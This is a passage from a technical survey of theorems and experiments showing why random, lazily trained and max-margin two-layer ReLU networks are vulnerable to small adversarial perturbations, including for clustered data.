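|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | grows with d but much smaller than d | many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | smooth, with bounded slope | above a constant and below exponential in d | one gradient step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | from about d·log²d to about exp(d^0.24) | one gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | almost any, including ReLU | any that grows with d | one gradient step |

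The case of extremely wide networks matters because, as m goes to infinity, a random network becomes a Gaussian process, a random function that much of the theory of wide networks starts from. An upper limit on the width would have left open the possibility that such networks are more robust than narrower ones, but Montanari and Wu show that they are not.

They also give an exception, in which the activation is max(t − 1, 0) and x is much shorter than √d. Then every wᵢ·x is far below 1, so every neuron outputs zero, and the network's output stays at zero after any small perturbation. This can't happen with the ReLU, because its threshold is at zero and rescaling the input only rescales the output.

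Several of these results extend to random networks with more layers, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) covers convolutional networks.

### When training barely moves the weights

Results for random networks may not apply to the trained networks used in practice. Training might turn the gradient towards the data, as in the earlier example with the inputs u and −u, where a weight vector along u kept the boundary as far from them as possible.

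Training a very wide network doesn't have to move its weights far from their starting values. If the weight vectors of all m neurons move the same small distance, each in whichever direction helps, their contributions add up, so each vector has to move only by order 1/√m to change the output by order 1. Researchers call this lazy training. A network that stays so close to its start behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, which makes it possible to prove that gradient descent fits the data and that the trained network works on new inputs. Lazy training became a standard setting in deep learning theory for this reason.

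Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that networks in this setting are still fragile. They scale the inputs to length 1 instead of √d and draw the weights from N(0, I), so wᵢ has length about √d. This is the same random network in different units. They call a network lazy if every weight vector is within C₀/√m of its starting point, where C₀ is a constant. With d = 10,000, a million neurons and C₀ = 10, a weight vector of length about 100 may move by at most 0.01.

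For any fixed input, with high probability over the random start, the following holds for every lazy network simultaneously: one gradient step of order 1/√d flips the prediction. In the original units, the step has order 1 and the input has length √d. The result therefore holds whatever algorithm or data produced the weights, even if someone chose them specifically to protect this input. As a corollary, for any data distribution on the sphere, perturbations of this order, up to logarithmic factors, can fool every lazy network on at least 90 per cent of the inputs. The network may still classify the unperturbed inputs almost perfectly.

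The proof follows the same three steps and bounds the damage that training can do to each.

- Moving the weights can shift the output by at most C₀, so it is still of order 1. A more careful count gives about C₀/2, because only half of the neurons are active.
- At a given input, the movement switches only neurons that started within C₀/√m of their threshold, which is at most of order √m neurons out of m. In the example with a million neurons, about 8,000 could switch. The gradient therefore keeps a length of order √d, which corresponds to order 1 in the original units.
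- The gradient still changes little over a short step, because only a small fraction of the neurons can switch even when both the weights and the input move.

This answers the objection for lazy networks. With the two inputs u and −u and C₀ = 10, lazy training can raise the output at u to about 5, but the gradient is still mostly the random initial gradient, which is nearly perpendicular to u. The boundary is then about 5/0.7 ≈ 7 away in the original units, instead of 100. Training has moved the boundary farther away by only a constant factor, while √d grows without limit.

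Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to every network whose weights are a positive multiple of a lazy network's weights, because this scaling doesn't change any predictions. The theorem therefore still applies if the weights are scaled up late in training.

The theorem seems to conflict with a 2019 result by Gao and colleagues, who proved that adversarial training, in which the network trains on perturbed inputs, does well in the lazy setting. Their proof assumes that a robust lazy network exists, and it bounds the error only on the training inputs. Wang and colleagues argue that the assumption may be false, although the two settings differ in details such as the smoothness of the activation. According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), Fu and Wang (2025) found that adversarial training makes robustness worse if it goes on for too long.

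Of the three claims about inevitability, the result of Wang and colleagues is closest to the one about capacity, because it rules out robust solutions throughout a region around the random initialization. It does not establish whether robust solutions exist outside that region, or which solutions gradient descent tends to find.

### How far the weights have to move

The theorem requires a width of at least d^2.4, which is almost nine million neurons for a 784-pixel MNIST image. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 to 100,000 neurons in their experiments, so they tested whether the behaviour extends to narrower networks than the proof covers.

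The experiments used depth-two ReLU networks trained to tell the handwritten digits 0 and 1 apart. The 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images were resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. Training stopped as soon as any neuron's weights had moved further than C₀/√m, with C₀ between 10 and 40. All the networks had a test error below 1 per cent. The smallest gradient step that flipped a prediction, relative to the norm of the image, shrank roughly like 1/√d as the number of pixels, d, grew. Flipping a prediction took larger perturbations in networks whose weights were allowed to move further.

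In a second experiment, they used adversarial training and, after every step, moved any weight vector outside the allowed region back to its edge. With 1,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, the networks withstood PGD attacks shorter than about 5/√d, but their robust accuracy fell to zero for slightly longer ones. For full-size images, 5/√d is 0.18, so the perturbation is nearly a fifth as long as the image. That is much smaller than the change needed to turn a 0 into a 1 by averaging, but much larger than the 0.2 per cent that fools deep image classifiers. For 25-pixel images, 5/√d is 1, so the perturbation is as long as the image itself. The experiment supports the growth rate in the theorem more than it supports a claim about imperceptible changes.

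Then they fixed the perturbation length at 0.2 and the image size at 784 pixels, and varied how far each weight vector could move. Robust accuracy quickly dropped to zero when this limit fell below about 25/√m. Just above that value, adversarial training produced networks that withstood every PGD attack. With m = 1,000 neurons, 25/√m is 0.79, while a random weight vector has length 28, so moving each weight vector by about 3 per cent of its length was enough to make the network robust to these attacks.

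PGD can miss adversarial examples. These networks were also trained adversarially, so ordinary training might not find a robust network even when it can reach one. Still, the experiment indicates that the theorem's limit of order 1/√m reflects a real change in behaviour and is not there only to make the proof work.

Daniely and Schacham used ordinary training, with no limit on how far the weights could move, to teach networks to separate even from odd MNIST digits. The networks had between two and eight layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. They attacked 1,000 images, each with Euclidean norm 28, and for most of them found an adversarial example a few units away. No theorem about random or lazy weights explains this result, because nothing kept the weights near their initial values.

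### Sensitivity under different kinds of training

*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) compares lazy training with other simplified kinds of training on one task. The network has to predict x·Bx plus a constant, where B is a fixed matrix and x is a Gaussian input. It has unlimited training data, so noise and scarce examples can't cause any fragility. Since the target is a number and has no class to flip, Dohmatob and Bietti measured sensitivity, which is the average squared length of the network's gradient divided by the same average for the true function. They measured test error relative to that of a network that always outputs 0.

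- When training moves the hidden weights freely, and the activation is a square, the network learns the m strongest components of B. Its sensitivity is the share of B that these components make up, and its test error is the remaining share.
- When the hidden weights stay random and only the output weights learn (the random features model), the sensitivity of a very wide network is α² and its test error is 1 − α². The number α, at most 1, measures how well the distribution of the random weights matches B.
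- When the hidden weights move, but the analysis keeps only the first-order effect of the movement (the neural tangent model), and B is a multiple of the identity, the sensitivity is m/d and the test error is 1 − m/d, up to m = d.

In each case sensitivity and test error add up to 1. Dohmatob and Bietti call this a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but it is mild because the network is never more sensitive than the target function. A network that has learned half of the target has half of its squared slope, and one that has learned all of it is exactly as sensitive as the target. When the network's output is also a quadratic function, the sum of 1 follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The best fit is perpendicular to the remaining error, so their squared sizes add up to that of the target, and the average squared slope of a quadratic function is proportional to its variance.

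The neural tangent model leaves out the function that the random network computes before training, although lazy training starts from that function. Dohmatob and Bietti also analysed the model with this function included. According to their theorem, the initial function leaves the test error unchanged on average but increases the model's total sensitivity by the amount of its own. They report that simulations with d = 450, up to 1,500 neurons and a million training examples matched their formulas. In their account, a large random initialization therefore makes a lazily trained network less robust without affecting its accuracy.

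However, the two halves of the theorem conflict once m reaches d. At that width the test error tends to 0. The network's output and the target are both quadratic functions, and if two such functions are almost equal on average, so are their slopes. The sensitivity must then tend to 1, with no contribution from the initial function. More generally, the trainable part of this model can cancel the initial function exactly, so training to the best fit on unlimited data would remove it.

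The concern is more convincing when data are limited. In a linearised network with more weights than examples, gradient descent changes only the combinations of weights that affect the outputs on the examples, so whatever the other combinations contributed to the initial function remains. Wang and colleagues proved that, as a consequence, the gradient of a lazy network trained for classification is still mostly its random initial gradient.

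*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023) removes the initial function by starting from a network whose neurons come in identical pairs with opposite output weights, so that the output is 0 everywhere before training. The theorem of Wang and colleagues does not cover such a network, because its proof relies on an initial gradient of order √d, and here that gradient is zero. The trained model's sensitivity also depends on the activation. For example, the hyperbolic tangent and the square behave in qualitatively different ways.

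But starting at zero doesn't guarantee robustness, because fitting the data can require steep slopes. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, considered random features and neural tangent models that memorise even a fraction of their n training examples. In a neural tangent model whose width is proportional to d, the root-mean-square length of the gradient must be at least of order √(n/m). This bound has the same form as the one Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured for all depth-two networks, but it applies only to these linearised models. For very wide models of both kinds, with d at least of order n, the bound is √n, and extra neurons no longer help. Dohmatob also showed that the least-squares solution with the smallest weights attains these bounds, so they are tight.

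### Networks that learn features

In all the linearised models, the features are fixed before training, so the network does not develop new ones to suit the task. Features are the quantities that the hidden layer passes on to the rest of the computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes random features, where training changes only the output weights, from lazy training of the hidden weights, which combines a richer set of fixed features.

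*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that whether a wide network trains lazily or learns features depends on the relationship between its width, learning rate and initial weight size. Feature learning can greatly reduce the number of training examples a network needs when its initial features are poorly suited to the task. An account of adversarial examples that covers only lazy networks therefore leaves out the kind of training that distinguishes neural networks from linear regression on fixed features.

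Feature learning also removes the randomness these proofs depend on. At d = 10,000, the cosine of the angle between a random weight vector and a given input is typically 0.01. In the two toy networks described earlier, the cosine between a neuron's weight vector and its own training input is 1. Only one of those networks is robust, so alignment with the data does not by itself determine whether a network is robust. Many networks fit the data, and whether the trained one is robust depends on which of them training selects.

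## Proofs for networks trained to the largest margin

If training continues after a network has fitted all its examples, the weights keep growing, and theorems that require them to stay near their random starting values may not apply. Vardi and colleagues proved that depth-two ReLU networks trained this way can still be fragile at their training inputs, even though a robust network fits the same data. They started from earlier theorems about which networks this training can lead to, and showed that all of those networks are fragile.

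### Which networks training can select

Under the exponential loss, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to exp(−q), where q is the label times the output. If two examples have q = 10 and q = 12, the second has about 14 per cent as much influence as the first. If the weights grow until these values are 100 and 120, the second has about two billionths as much. Late in training, therefore, practically only the examples with the smallest q still influence the weights.

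Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved this observation for homogeneous networks, whose output scales by a fixed power of α when all their parameters scale by α. The depth-two network is homogeneous because its output scales by α². Its normalised margin is the output margin divided by ‖θ‖², where θ is the list of all its weights and biases, so scaling up θ doesn't change the normalised margin. Lyu and Li defined a smoothed version by replacing the output margin with log(1/total loss), and proved that it never falls once the total exponential loss is below 1. The two versions differ by at most (log n)/‖θ‖², which shrinks to zero as the weights grow.

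What training approaches in the limit is a solution, in a weak sense, of the following problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yⱼf(xⱼ) ≥ 1 for every example j.

Finding the smallest weights with output margin 1 is the same as finding the direction of θ with the largest normalised margin, because rescaling the weights of any network that fits the data can make its output margin exactly 1. Lyu and Li showed that if the direction θ/‖θ‖ converges, it converges to the direction of a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of this problem, which is a point that satisfies the first-order conditions every optimum must meet.

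They could not rule out that the direction of the parameter vector θ keeps changing forever, and they gave a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles endlessly. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that for a broad class of functions, including homogeneous ReLU networks, the path traced by θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so the direction converges.

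The combined theorem assumes that at some point in training the total loss falls below 1 for the exponential loss, or below log 2 for the logistic loss. At that point, the network classifies every training example correctly. As training continues, the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to that of a KKT point.

For a linear classifier, a KKT point is always the global optimum, as *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that with a hidden layer, gradient flow can end at a KKT point that is not globally optimal. The starting weights can influence which KKT point training reaches. Vardi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by proving fragility for every KKT point.

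### What the conditions imply for the weights

At a KKT point every example j has a multiplier λⱼ ≥ 0, which is zero unless yⱼf(xⱼ) is exactly 1. The parameters are the sum of the gradients of yⱼf(xⱼ) with respect to θ, each multiplied by λⱼ. For the hidden neurons this gives

wᵢ = aᵢ Σⱼ λⱼsᵢⱼyⱼxⱼ,  bᵢ = aᵢ Σⱼ λⱼsᵢⱼyⱼ.

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron i is active on example j and 0 if it is inactive. If the neuron is exactly at its threshold, sᵢⱼ can be any value from 0 to 1.

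Every weight vector is thus a combination of training inputs, with no separate term left from the random initialization. Each neuron's bias is the sum of the same coefficients, as if every input had one extra coordinate equal to 1. The squares of the other d coordinates add up to d, so the biases stay small compared with what the neurons receive from the data. The robust network needs large biases.

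### A robust network for the same data

Suppose that all inputs have length √d and that no inner product between two different inputs exceeds rd in absolute value, for some r below 1. Vardi and colleagues construct a network with one neuron per example:

aⱼ = yⱼ,  wⱼ = 2xⱼ / (d(1 − r)),  bⱼ = −(1 + r)/(1 − r).

On its own example, neuron j receives 2/(1 − r) − (1 + r)/(1 − r) = 1. On any other example it receives at most 2r/(1 − r) − (1 + r)/(1 − r) = −1, so it is off. The network therefore outputs the correct label on each training example. Each weight vector has length 2/(√d(1 − r)), so a perturbation of length (1 − r)√d/4 changes what a neuron receives by at most ½, and the example's own neuron stays on while the others stay off. The same argument works for any perturbation shorter than (1 − r)√d/2.

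The condition on inner products is mild in high dimension. Vardi and colleagues prove that for inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, r = ½ is enough with high probability, even if n grows like any fixed power of d. For 10,000 random inputs with 10,000 coordinates, the largest inner product is typically below 600, so r is about 0.06 and the network withstands perturbations of size up to about 47. The construction works for any labels, but it needs at least as many neurons as examples and guarantees robustness only at the training inputs.

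### The example with perpendicular inputs

The toy example from the first section comes from the same paper. Each of its 10,000 inputs has the value 100 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The robust network, which has biases of −1, is the construction above with r = 0. No perturbation shorter than 50 changes how it classifies an input, whereas a perturbation of length 2√2 changes the classification by the network without biases.

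Training avoids the robust network because its value of ½‖θ‖², the objective that the margin problem minimizes, is much larger than the fragile network's. The robust network's objective is about 10,002, almost all of it from the biases of −1 and the output weights that go with them. The fragile network has no biases, and its objective is about 5,000. Dividing a neuron's output weight by some number and multiplying its weight vector by the same number leaves f unchanged, and the best such rescaling lowers the fragile network's objective to 100. Rescaling doesn't lower the robust network's objective. Both networks have output margin 1, so the fragile network achieves the same margin with an objective about a hundred times smaller, and training tends to reduce this objective.

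Even the network without biases is not a KKT point when the biases are trainable, because the formula for bᵢ would make its biases slightly positive. One can solve the conditions by hand, though, and two neurons are enough. Let P be the sum of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to positive inputs and N the sum of the other 5,000. The network is

f(x) = σ(0.0075P − 0.0025N + 0.25) − σ(0.0075N − 0.0025P + 0.25).

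At a positive training input, P = 100 and N = 0. The neuron for the positive class receives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and the neuron for the negative class receives −0.25 + 0.25 = 0, which is its threshold. Once each neuron is rescaled so that its output weight has the same magnitude as the vector of its input weights and bias, all the KKT conditions hold, with the same multiplier for every example and s = ⅓ wherever a neuron is at its threshold. The objective is now about 1.22.

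An attacker can perturb a positive input to this network by lowering each of the first 5,000 coordinates by 0.01 and raising each of the others by 0.01. Both P and N become 50, both neurons receive 0.5, and the output is 0. The perturbation has length 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the boundary is at distance 1 from the input, a fiftieth of the distance the robust network withstands.

### Why a larger margin can mean less robustness

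Lyu and Li drew the opposite conclusion from their theorem, that longer training could make networks more robust. At output margin 1, the Lipschitz certificate described earlier guarantees a distance of at least 1/L at every training input. For a depth-two network, L is at most ½‖θ‖², so the distance is at least 2/‖θ‖², and minimising ½‖θ‖² maximises this bound.

They tested this on MNIST with a four-layer convolutional network. Its loss fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ after 38 passes through the data to about 10⁻⁸⁸² after 10,000 passes. The normalised margin rose about twentyfold, and the share of images that resisted a standard attack rose noticeably, on both training and test images. But between pass 935 and pass 10,000, the margin more than doubled while robustness at some perturbation sizes hardly changed or didn't improve.

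In the perpendicular example, the less robust network has the better guarantee. The guaranteed distance is 1/1.22, or about 0.8, for the fragile two-neuron network, whose true distance is 1. For the robust network, the guaranteed distance is 0.0001 and the true distance is 50. The robust network's guarantee is useless because its steep slopes and large weights lower the guarantee but do no harm near the training inputs.

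These results are consistent with the MNIST experiment. Longer training can make a network more robust than it was earlier, as Lyu and Li observed, and still leave it far less robust than another network that fits the same data. Lyu and Li did not compare their trained network with another network of that kind.

### The theorem on non-robustness

Vardi and colleagues consider n training inputs of length √d. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, and let c be the share of the smaller class. The theorem requires

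n ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

Take any KKT point of the margin problem, with any number of neurons. There is then a perturbation

z = η Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ, with η > 0 and length at most of order √(d/(c²n)),

such that f(x − z) ≤ −1 at every positive training input x and f(x + z) ≥ 1 at every negative one.

The guaranteed perturbation gets shorter as the number of training examples, n, grows. With perpendicular inputs and n proportional to d, its length stays bounded however large d becomes, while the inputs have length √d. For inputs drawn at random from the sphere, the inner products are larger and n can only be of order √d/log d. The perturbation then has length of order d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, which is still much less than √d when d is large.

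The perpendicular example illustrates the theorem but doesn't meet its size condition, because it has n = d = 10,000. With p = 0 and d = 10,000, the condition allows at most 3,333 examples. For 3,332 examples, half in each class, the steps in the proof give a perturbation of length about 8.7, while the robust network withstands perturbations of length 50. (The final constant stated in the proof, 18√2, is much looser and would give 88.) A two-neuron KKT network like the one above has its boundary at distance √(d/n), or about 1.7 here, from each training input, so the rate in the theorem is right for such data.

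The numbers are less favourable for random inputs. With d = 10,000, the condition typically allows only about a dozen examples, and the perturbation given by the proof has length about 200, twice that of an input. By the same calculation, d has to reach several million before the guaranteed perturbation is shorter than those the robust network withstands. For random data of ordinary size, the theorem therefore describes only a trend as d grows, and the evidence for small adversarial perturbations comes from experiments.

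### How the proof works

For simplicity, we assume that every output weight is +1 or −1, as Vardi and colleagues do in their outline. We call a neuron positive or negative according to the sign of its output weight. By the formulas for wᵢ and bᵢ, a neuron's input on a training example is a weighted sum with one term for each example in the training set. The term for the example itself has size d + 1 times its weight λⱼsᵢⱼ, and every other term has size at most p + 1 times its weight. The condition on n ensures that n(p + 1) is at most (d + 1)/3. The proof has three parts.

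**Every training example has output margin exactly 1.** Suppose some example had a larger margin. Its multiplier would be zero, so the weights would not contain it, and its output would come entirely from the small terms of other examples. For those terms to add up to more than 1, a second example would need a total weight of more than 3/(d + 1) over the neurons of one sign. If those neurons push the output toward the second example's class, its own term would contribute more than 3 to its output margin. The small terms could cancel at most two thirds of that, a third through the neurons of each sign, so its margin would also exceed 1. Its multiplier would then be zero, which contradicts its large weight. If the neurons push toward the opposite class, a similar count shows that they could not be active on the second example with so large a weight.

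**Moving from a positive input x to x − z does not increase the output of any positive neuron.** Let u = Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ, the direction of z. A positive neuron's weight vector is a sum of the vectors yⱼxⱼ with nonnegative weights. Each yⱼxⱼ has inner product d with itself and at least −p with every other term of u, so its inner product with u is at least d − np, which is positive by the size condition. Subtracting z therefore cannot increase the input to a positive neuron, whether the neuron is on or off.

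**The same move raises the total output of the negative neurons by at least 2.** The inputs to these neurons rise, by the argument just given with the sign reversed. But a negative neuron may be off at x, in which case the first part of the rise doesn't change its output, so Vardi and colleagues split the move into two stages. If a neuron is off at x, its weight vector has no x term, so only the small terms can hold it below its threshold. A step of η₁ = (p + 1)/(d − np) along −u is enough to bring every negative neuron up to its threshold.

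From there on, any rise in a neuron's input raises its output. The negative neurons had to produce an output of −1 on at least cn negative examples, so their weights add up to at least about cn/d. A second step η₂, of order 1/(cn), then raises their total output by 2.

The output at x was exactly 1. The positive neurons now contribute no more than before and the negative ones subtract at least 2 more, so the new output is at most −1. For negative inputs the signs are reversed.

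The n terms of u are nearly perpendicular, so u has length of order √(nd). Multiplying u by a step of order 1/(cn) gives z a length of order √(d/n)/c. Moving along u changes the input's inner product with all n training examples at once, each in the harmful direction, while the length of u grows only like √n. This resembles the way many small aligned changes to coordinates add up in a linear classifier, with training examples in place of coordinates.

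### One perturbation for all examples and all networks

The vector z is a universal perturbation for the whole training set. The random networks of the previous section also have a universal direction, Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ, but it depends on their random weights, so the directions for two independent networks are almost perpendicular. At a KKT point, substituting the formula for wᵢ turns Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ into a combination of the vectors yⱼxⱼ with nonnegative coefficients, so the trained network's direction is built from the data.

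The perturbation in the theorem can be constructed without knowing the trained network, since the step η depends only on n, d, p and c. The same z therefore works against every depth-two network that gradient flow could reach on this data set, whatever its width and starting weights. Vardi and colleagues relate this to the transfer of adversarial examples between separately trained networks, which experimenters had observed long before.

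The theorem covers transfer only between networks trained on the same data, because the vector Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ depends on the training set. If the labels are random, as in the experiments below, the vectors for two independent training sets are nearly perpendicular, and the argument gives no reason to expect transfer. Natural data sets of the same kind have more in common, but the theorem does not establish how similar z would be for two such sets.

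### Experiments with more examples than the theorem allows

Vardi and colleagues trained depth-two ReLU networks on inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius √d, with random labels and d between 100 and 1,000. The number of examples ranged from d^0.5 to d^1.5, or about 32 to 32,000 at d = 1,000. They minimized the exponential loss using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 5,000, which is ordinary gradient descent for smaller data sets. To get close to the limit, they raised the learning rate by 10 per cent every 100 steps and stopped only when the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. They averaged each result over five runs.

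A finite training run doesn't reach a KKT point exactly, so they counted an example as being on the margin if its output was within 10 per cent of the smallest. They then moved all these examples along the direction from the theorem and recorded the shortest distance at which all had flipped.

With 1,000 neurons, this length was far below √d for every number of examples they tried. All examples were on the margin when n was d^0.5, as were at least 92 per cent of those in the larger data sets. Moving the inputs along a single direction therefore flipped the network's output on almost the whole training set. With n = d, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely affected the length. The logistic loss and Gaussian inputs gave similar results.

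These experiments exceed the theorem's limit on n by more than the exponents suggest. At d = 1,000, the theorem typically allows about five random examples, while the smallest data set has 32. Vardi and colleagues conjecture that this limit comes from their proof technique and that a much weaker condition would be enough, and the experimental results support this conjecture.

The runs on the largest data sets are weaker evidence that training causes the fragility. The robust construction needs one neuron per example, so 1,000 neurons are far too few for 32,000 examples, and there may be no robust network of that width. The runs with n = d and 8,000 neurons are stronger evidence, because the construction fits easily into that width and training still found a fragile network.

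### Where the theorem stops

The requirement that all inputs be nearly perpendicular excludes data with clusters, where inputs of the same kind have large inner products. A corollary relaxes this by requiring the proof's conditions only for the examples exactly on the margin. Examples whose output margin exceeds 1 have multiplier zero, so they drop out of the formulas for the weights. There can be any number of these examples, and they can contain clusters and have inputs of different lengths.

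The corollary guarantees flips only for the examples on the margin, and the perturbation is short only if there are many of them. Nobody can check its conditions before training, since they depend on which examples end up on the margin. The corollary helps little for large random data sets. In the experiments, nearly all examples were on the margin, so the set was still too large after excluding the rest.

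The theorem also concerns the limit of infinite training time. Vardi and colleagues' proof requires the weights to satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, but after a finite time they do so only approximately. The approach to the limit can be very slow because ‖θ‖ grows only like the square root of log t. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies this convergence from the perspective of robustness. Experiments by Vardi and colleagues suggest that a loss of 10⁻³⁰ is close enough to the limit, but practitioners rarely train a classifier that far.

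The results also depend on the training method. The implicit-bias theorem covers gradient flow for ReLU networks, but Lyu and Li's version for gradient descent with finite steps requires a smooth activation. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies two other widely used optimisers and defines the margin relative to a general norm of the weights. A different norm leads to different KKT conditions, under which each weight vector may no longer be a plain sum of training inputs. Vardi and colleagues left open whether some optimiser has an implicit bias towards robust networks.

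*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) shows that training also converges to KKT points in networks with residual connections or non-homogeneous activations, under conditions of near-homogeneity and strong separability. This result covers only where training ends. The proof that every KKT point is fragile relies on the explicit formulas for one hidden layer, so a deeper network would need a separate proof.

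The theorem guarantees flips only at training inputs. Vardi and colleagues reason that robustness should be easier to achieve there than on new inputs, which makes a failure on the training set more significant. But when the labels are random, a network can't learn anything that helps it classify new inputs. A network that had learned a real pattern might behave differently, so Frei and colleagues studied clustered data, where the trained network also classifies new inputs correctly.

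## Proofs for data that form clusters

Frei and colleagues require only that the cluster centres be nearly perpendicular. Examples within a cluster may be strongly correlated, so the training set can be much larger than the dimension d. Their theorem covers new inputs as well as training inputs.

### The cluster model

There are k clusters. Cluster j has a centre μⱼ of length √d and a label yⱼ of +1 or −1, which all its examples share. To draw an example, one picks a cluster at random and adds Gaussian noise to its centre:

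x = μⱼ + ξ,

where the coordinates of ξ are independent and have standard deviation τ, at most 1.

With τ = 1, the noise is as long as the centre. For d = 10,000 and perpendicular centres, both have length about 100, and an example has length about 141. Two examples from the same cluster are about 141 apart and have an inner product of about 10,000. Two examples from different clusters are about 200 apart, and their inner product is typically below 200 in absolute value.

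Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two centres. The theorems require

k(p + 4τ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4τ√d ln d + 1)/10.

Roughly, the combined interference from all clusters must be at most a tenth of d, the inner product between two examples of the same cluster. The number of clusters k can grow like √d, up to logarithmic factors, if the centres are random and τ = 1, and almost like d if the centres are exactly perpendicular and τ = 1/√d. But the constants make the condition strict. With d = 10,000, perpendicular centres and τ = 0.01, it allows 26 clusters. With τ = 1, even two clusters need about 1.4 million dimensions.

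The number of examples n must be at least k ln²d, so that every cluster very probably appears in the training set. It also has an upper limit, which grows faster than any power of d. With exponentially many examples, a few would land near the centre of a cluster with the opposite label and act like mislabelled data. For 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, the theorems cover training sets from about 2,200 examples to about 50 million, allowing a 1 per cent chance that the training set is unsuitable.

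### Accurate on new inputs, and fragile there

Gradient flow again approaches a KKT point of the margin problem. Frei and colleagues prove two things about every such point, whatever the width of the network. It classifies nearly all new examples correctly. And one vector flips nearly all of them:

z = ηu, where u = Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ and z has length at most of order √(d/(c²k)).

Here c is the fraction of clusters that belong to the class with fewer clusters. The attacker subtracts z from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. If c stays fixed while k grows, z becomes much shorter than √d.

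The robust construction from the previous section also works for clustered data, with one neuron per cluster instead of one per example. Neuron j computes σ(4μⱼ·x/d − 2) and has output weight yⱼ. A perturbation must have length about √d/2 to turn any neuron on or off. Frei and colleagues prove that this network withstands perturbations of length √d/8 at nearly all new inputs.

The perturbation z depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, unlike the one in the theorem of Vardi and colleagues. Two networks trained on separate samples therefore share the same adversarial direction.

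### Why every cluster contributes to the attack

At a KKT point, each weight vector is a combination of training inputs. For each cluster, we add up the coefficients of its examples over all neurons with positive output weights, multiplying each coefficient by the neuron's output weight. The main step of the proof is to show that this total is of order 1/d for every positive cluster. If it were much smaller, the network's output on the cluster's examples could not reach the required 1, because the other clusters contribute little. If it were much larger, the output on those examples would exceed 1, so their multipliers would be zero, which would make the total zero, a contradiction. The same holds for negative clusters and neurons with negative output weights.

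A new example from a positive cluster has an inner product of about d with each training example in its cluster. Multiplying this by a total of order 1/d gives an output of order 1 with the correct sign, which explains the accuracy. The proof also shows that the output is at most 2.

A step along u, by contrast, changes the inner products with the examples of all k clusters, and each change moves the output toward the opposite sign. Each unit of length changes the output by at least order √(c²k/d), so a step of order √(d/(c²k)) is enough to flip the sign. A neuron that is off at the original input needs an additional change to reach its threshold, and the proof handles this with the two-stage move from the previous section. Unlike in that section, the examples don't have to lie exactly on the margin.

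The constants are again large. With balanced classes and perpendicular centres, the perturbation in the proof is at least 18√(d/k) long, so it is shorter than √d/2 only when there are more than 1,296 clusters. A description of the trained weights shows that the true distance to the boundary can be much smaller.

### Each neuron becomes an average

The KKT argument determines only totals over all the neurons of one sign, not whether individual neurons specialise, and it applies only in the limit of infinitely long training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed ordinary gradient descent step by step. Their clusters have exactly perpendicular centres and noise with τ = 1, and the numbers of positive and negative clusters differ by at most a constant factor. They trained the hidden weights and biases with the logistic loss, starting from very small random values, and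 kept the output weights fixed.

After a finite number of steps, every neuron with a positive output weight has a weight vector close to

λ Σ μⱼ/d, summed over the positive clusters,

with the same λ for all neurons and only a small bias. The negative neurons have the corresponding sum over the negative clusters. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging, the features being the cluster centres. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* had conjectured that training leads to such a network, in a slightly different setting where the output weights are trainable too.

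Training arrives there in two phases. At the start, all outputs are close to zero, so every example has nearly the same influence on the weights. The clusters are wide enough that a neuron with random weights is active on some examples of every cluster. The first step therefore moves each positive neuron towards all the positive clusters together. Because the initial weights are tiny, this step determines the neuron's direction, and from then on the neuron is active on every positive training example.

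The loss then keeps the clusters in balance, because the examples in a cluster that lags behind have more influence on the weights until it catches up. The coefficients of all the clusters in a class therefore grow together, roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps. The coefficients of the opposite class stay near zero, because an example no longer changes a neuron's weights once the neuron is inactive on it.

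Unlike the KKT argument, this theorem does not assume that training fits the data, but it needs much stronger conditions. The dimension must be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of examples at least of order k⁷. With the unspecified constants set to 1, the theorem would require at least 10²⁰ dimensions for a hundred clusters. Li and colleagues say they chose these powers to simplify the calculations and that weaker conditions might be enough.

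### Where the factor of √k comes from

Take k perpendicular centres, half of them positive, and the averaging network

f(x) = σ(Σ₊ μⱼ·x/d) − σ(Σ₋ μⱼ·x/d),

where Σ₊ runs over the positive clusters and Σ₋ over the negative ones. At a positive centre, the first neuron receives 1 and the second receives 0, so the output is 1.

Now subtract tu, where u = Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ. The inner product with each positive centre, divided by d, falls by t, and with each negative centre it rises by t. The first neuron's input falls by tk/2 and the second's rises by tk/2, so the output is 1 − tk. It reaches zero at t = 1/k. Since the centres are perpendicular, u has length √(kd), and

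distance to the boundary = √(kd)/k = √(d/k).

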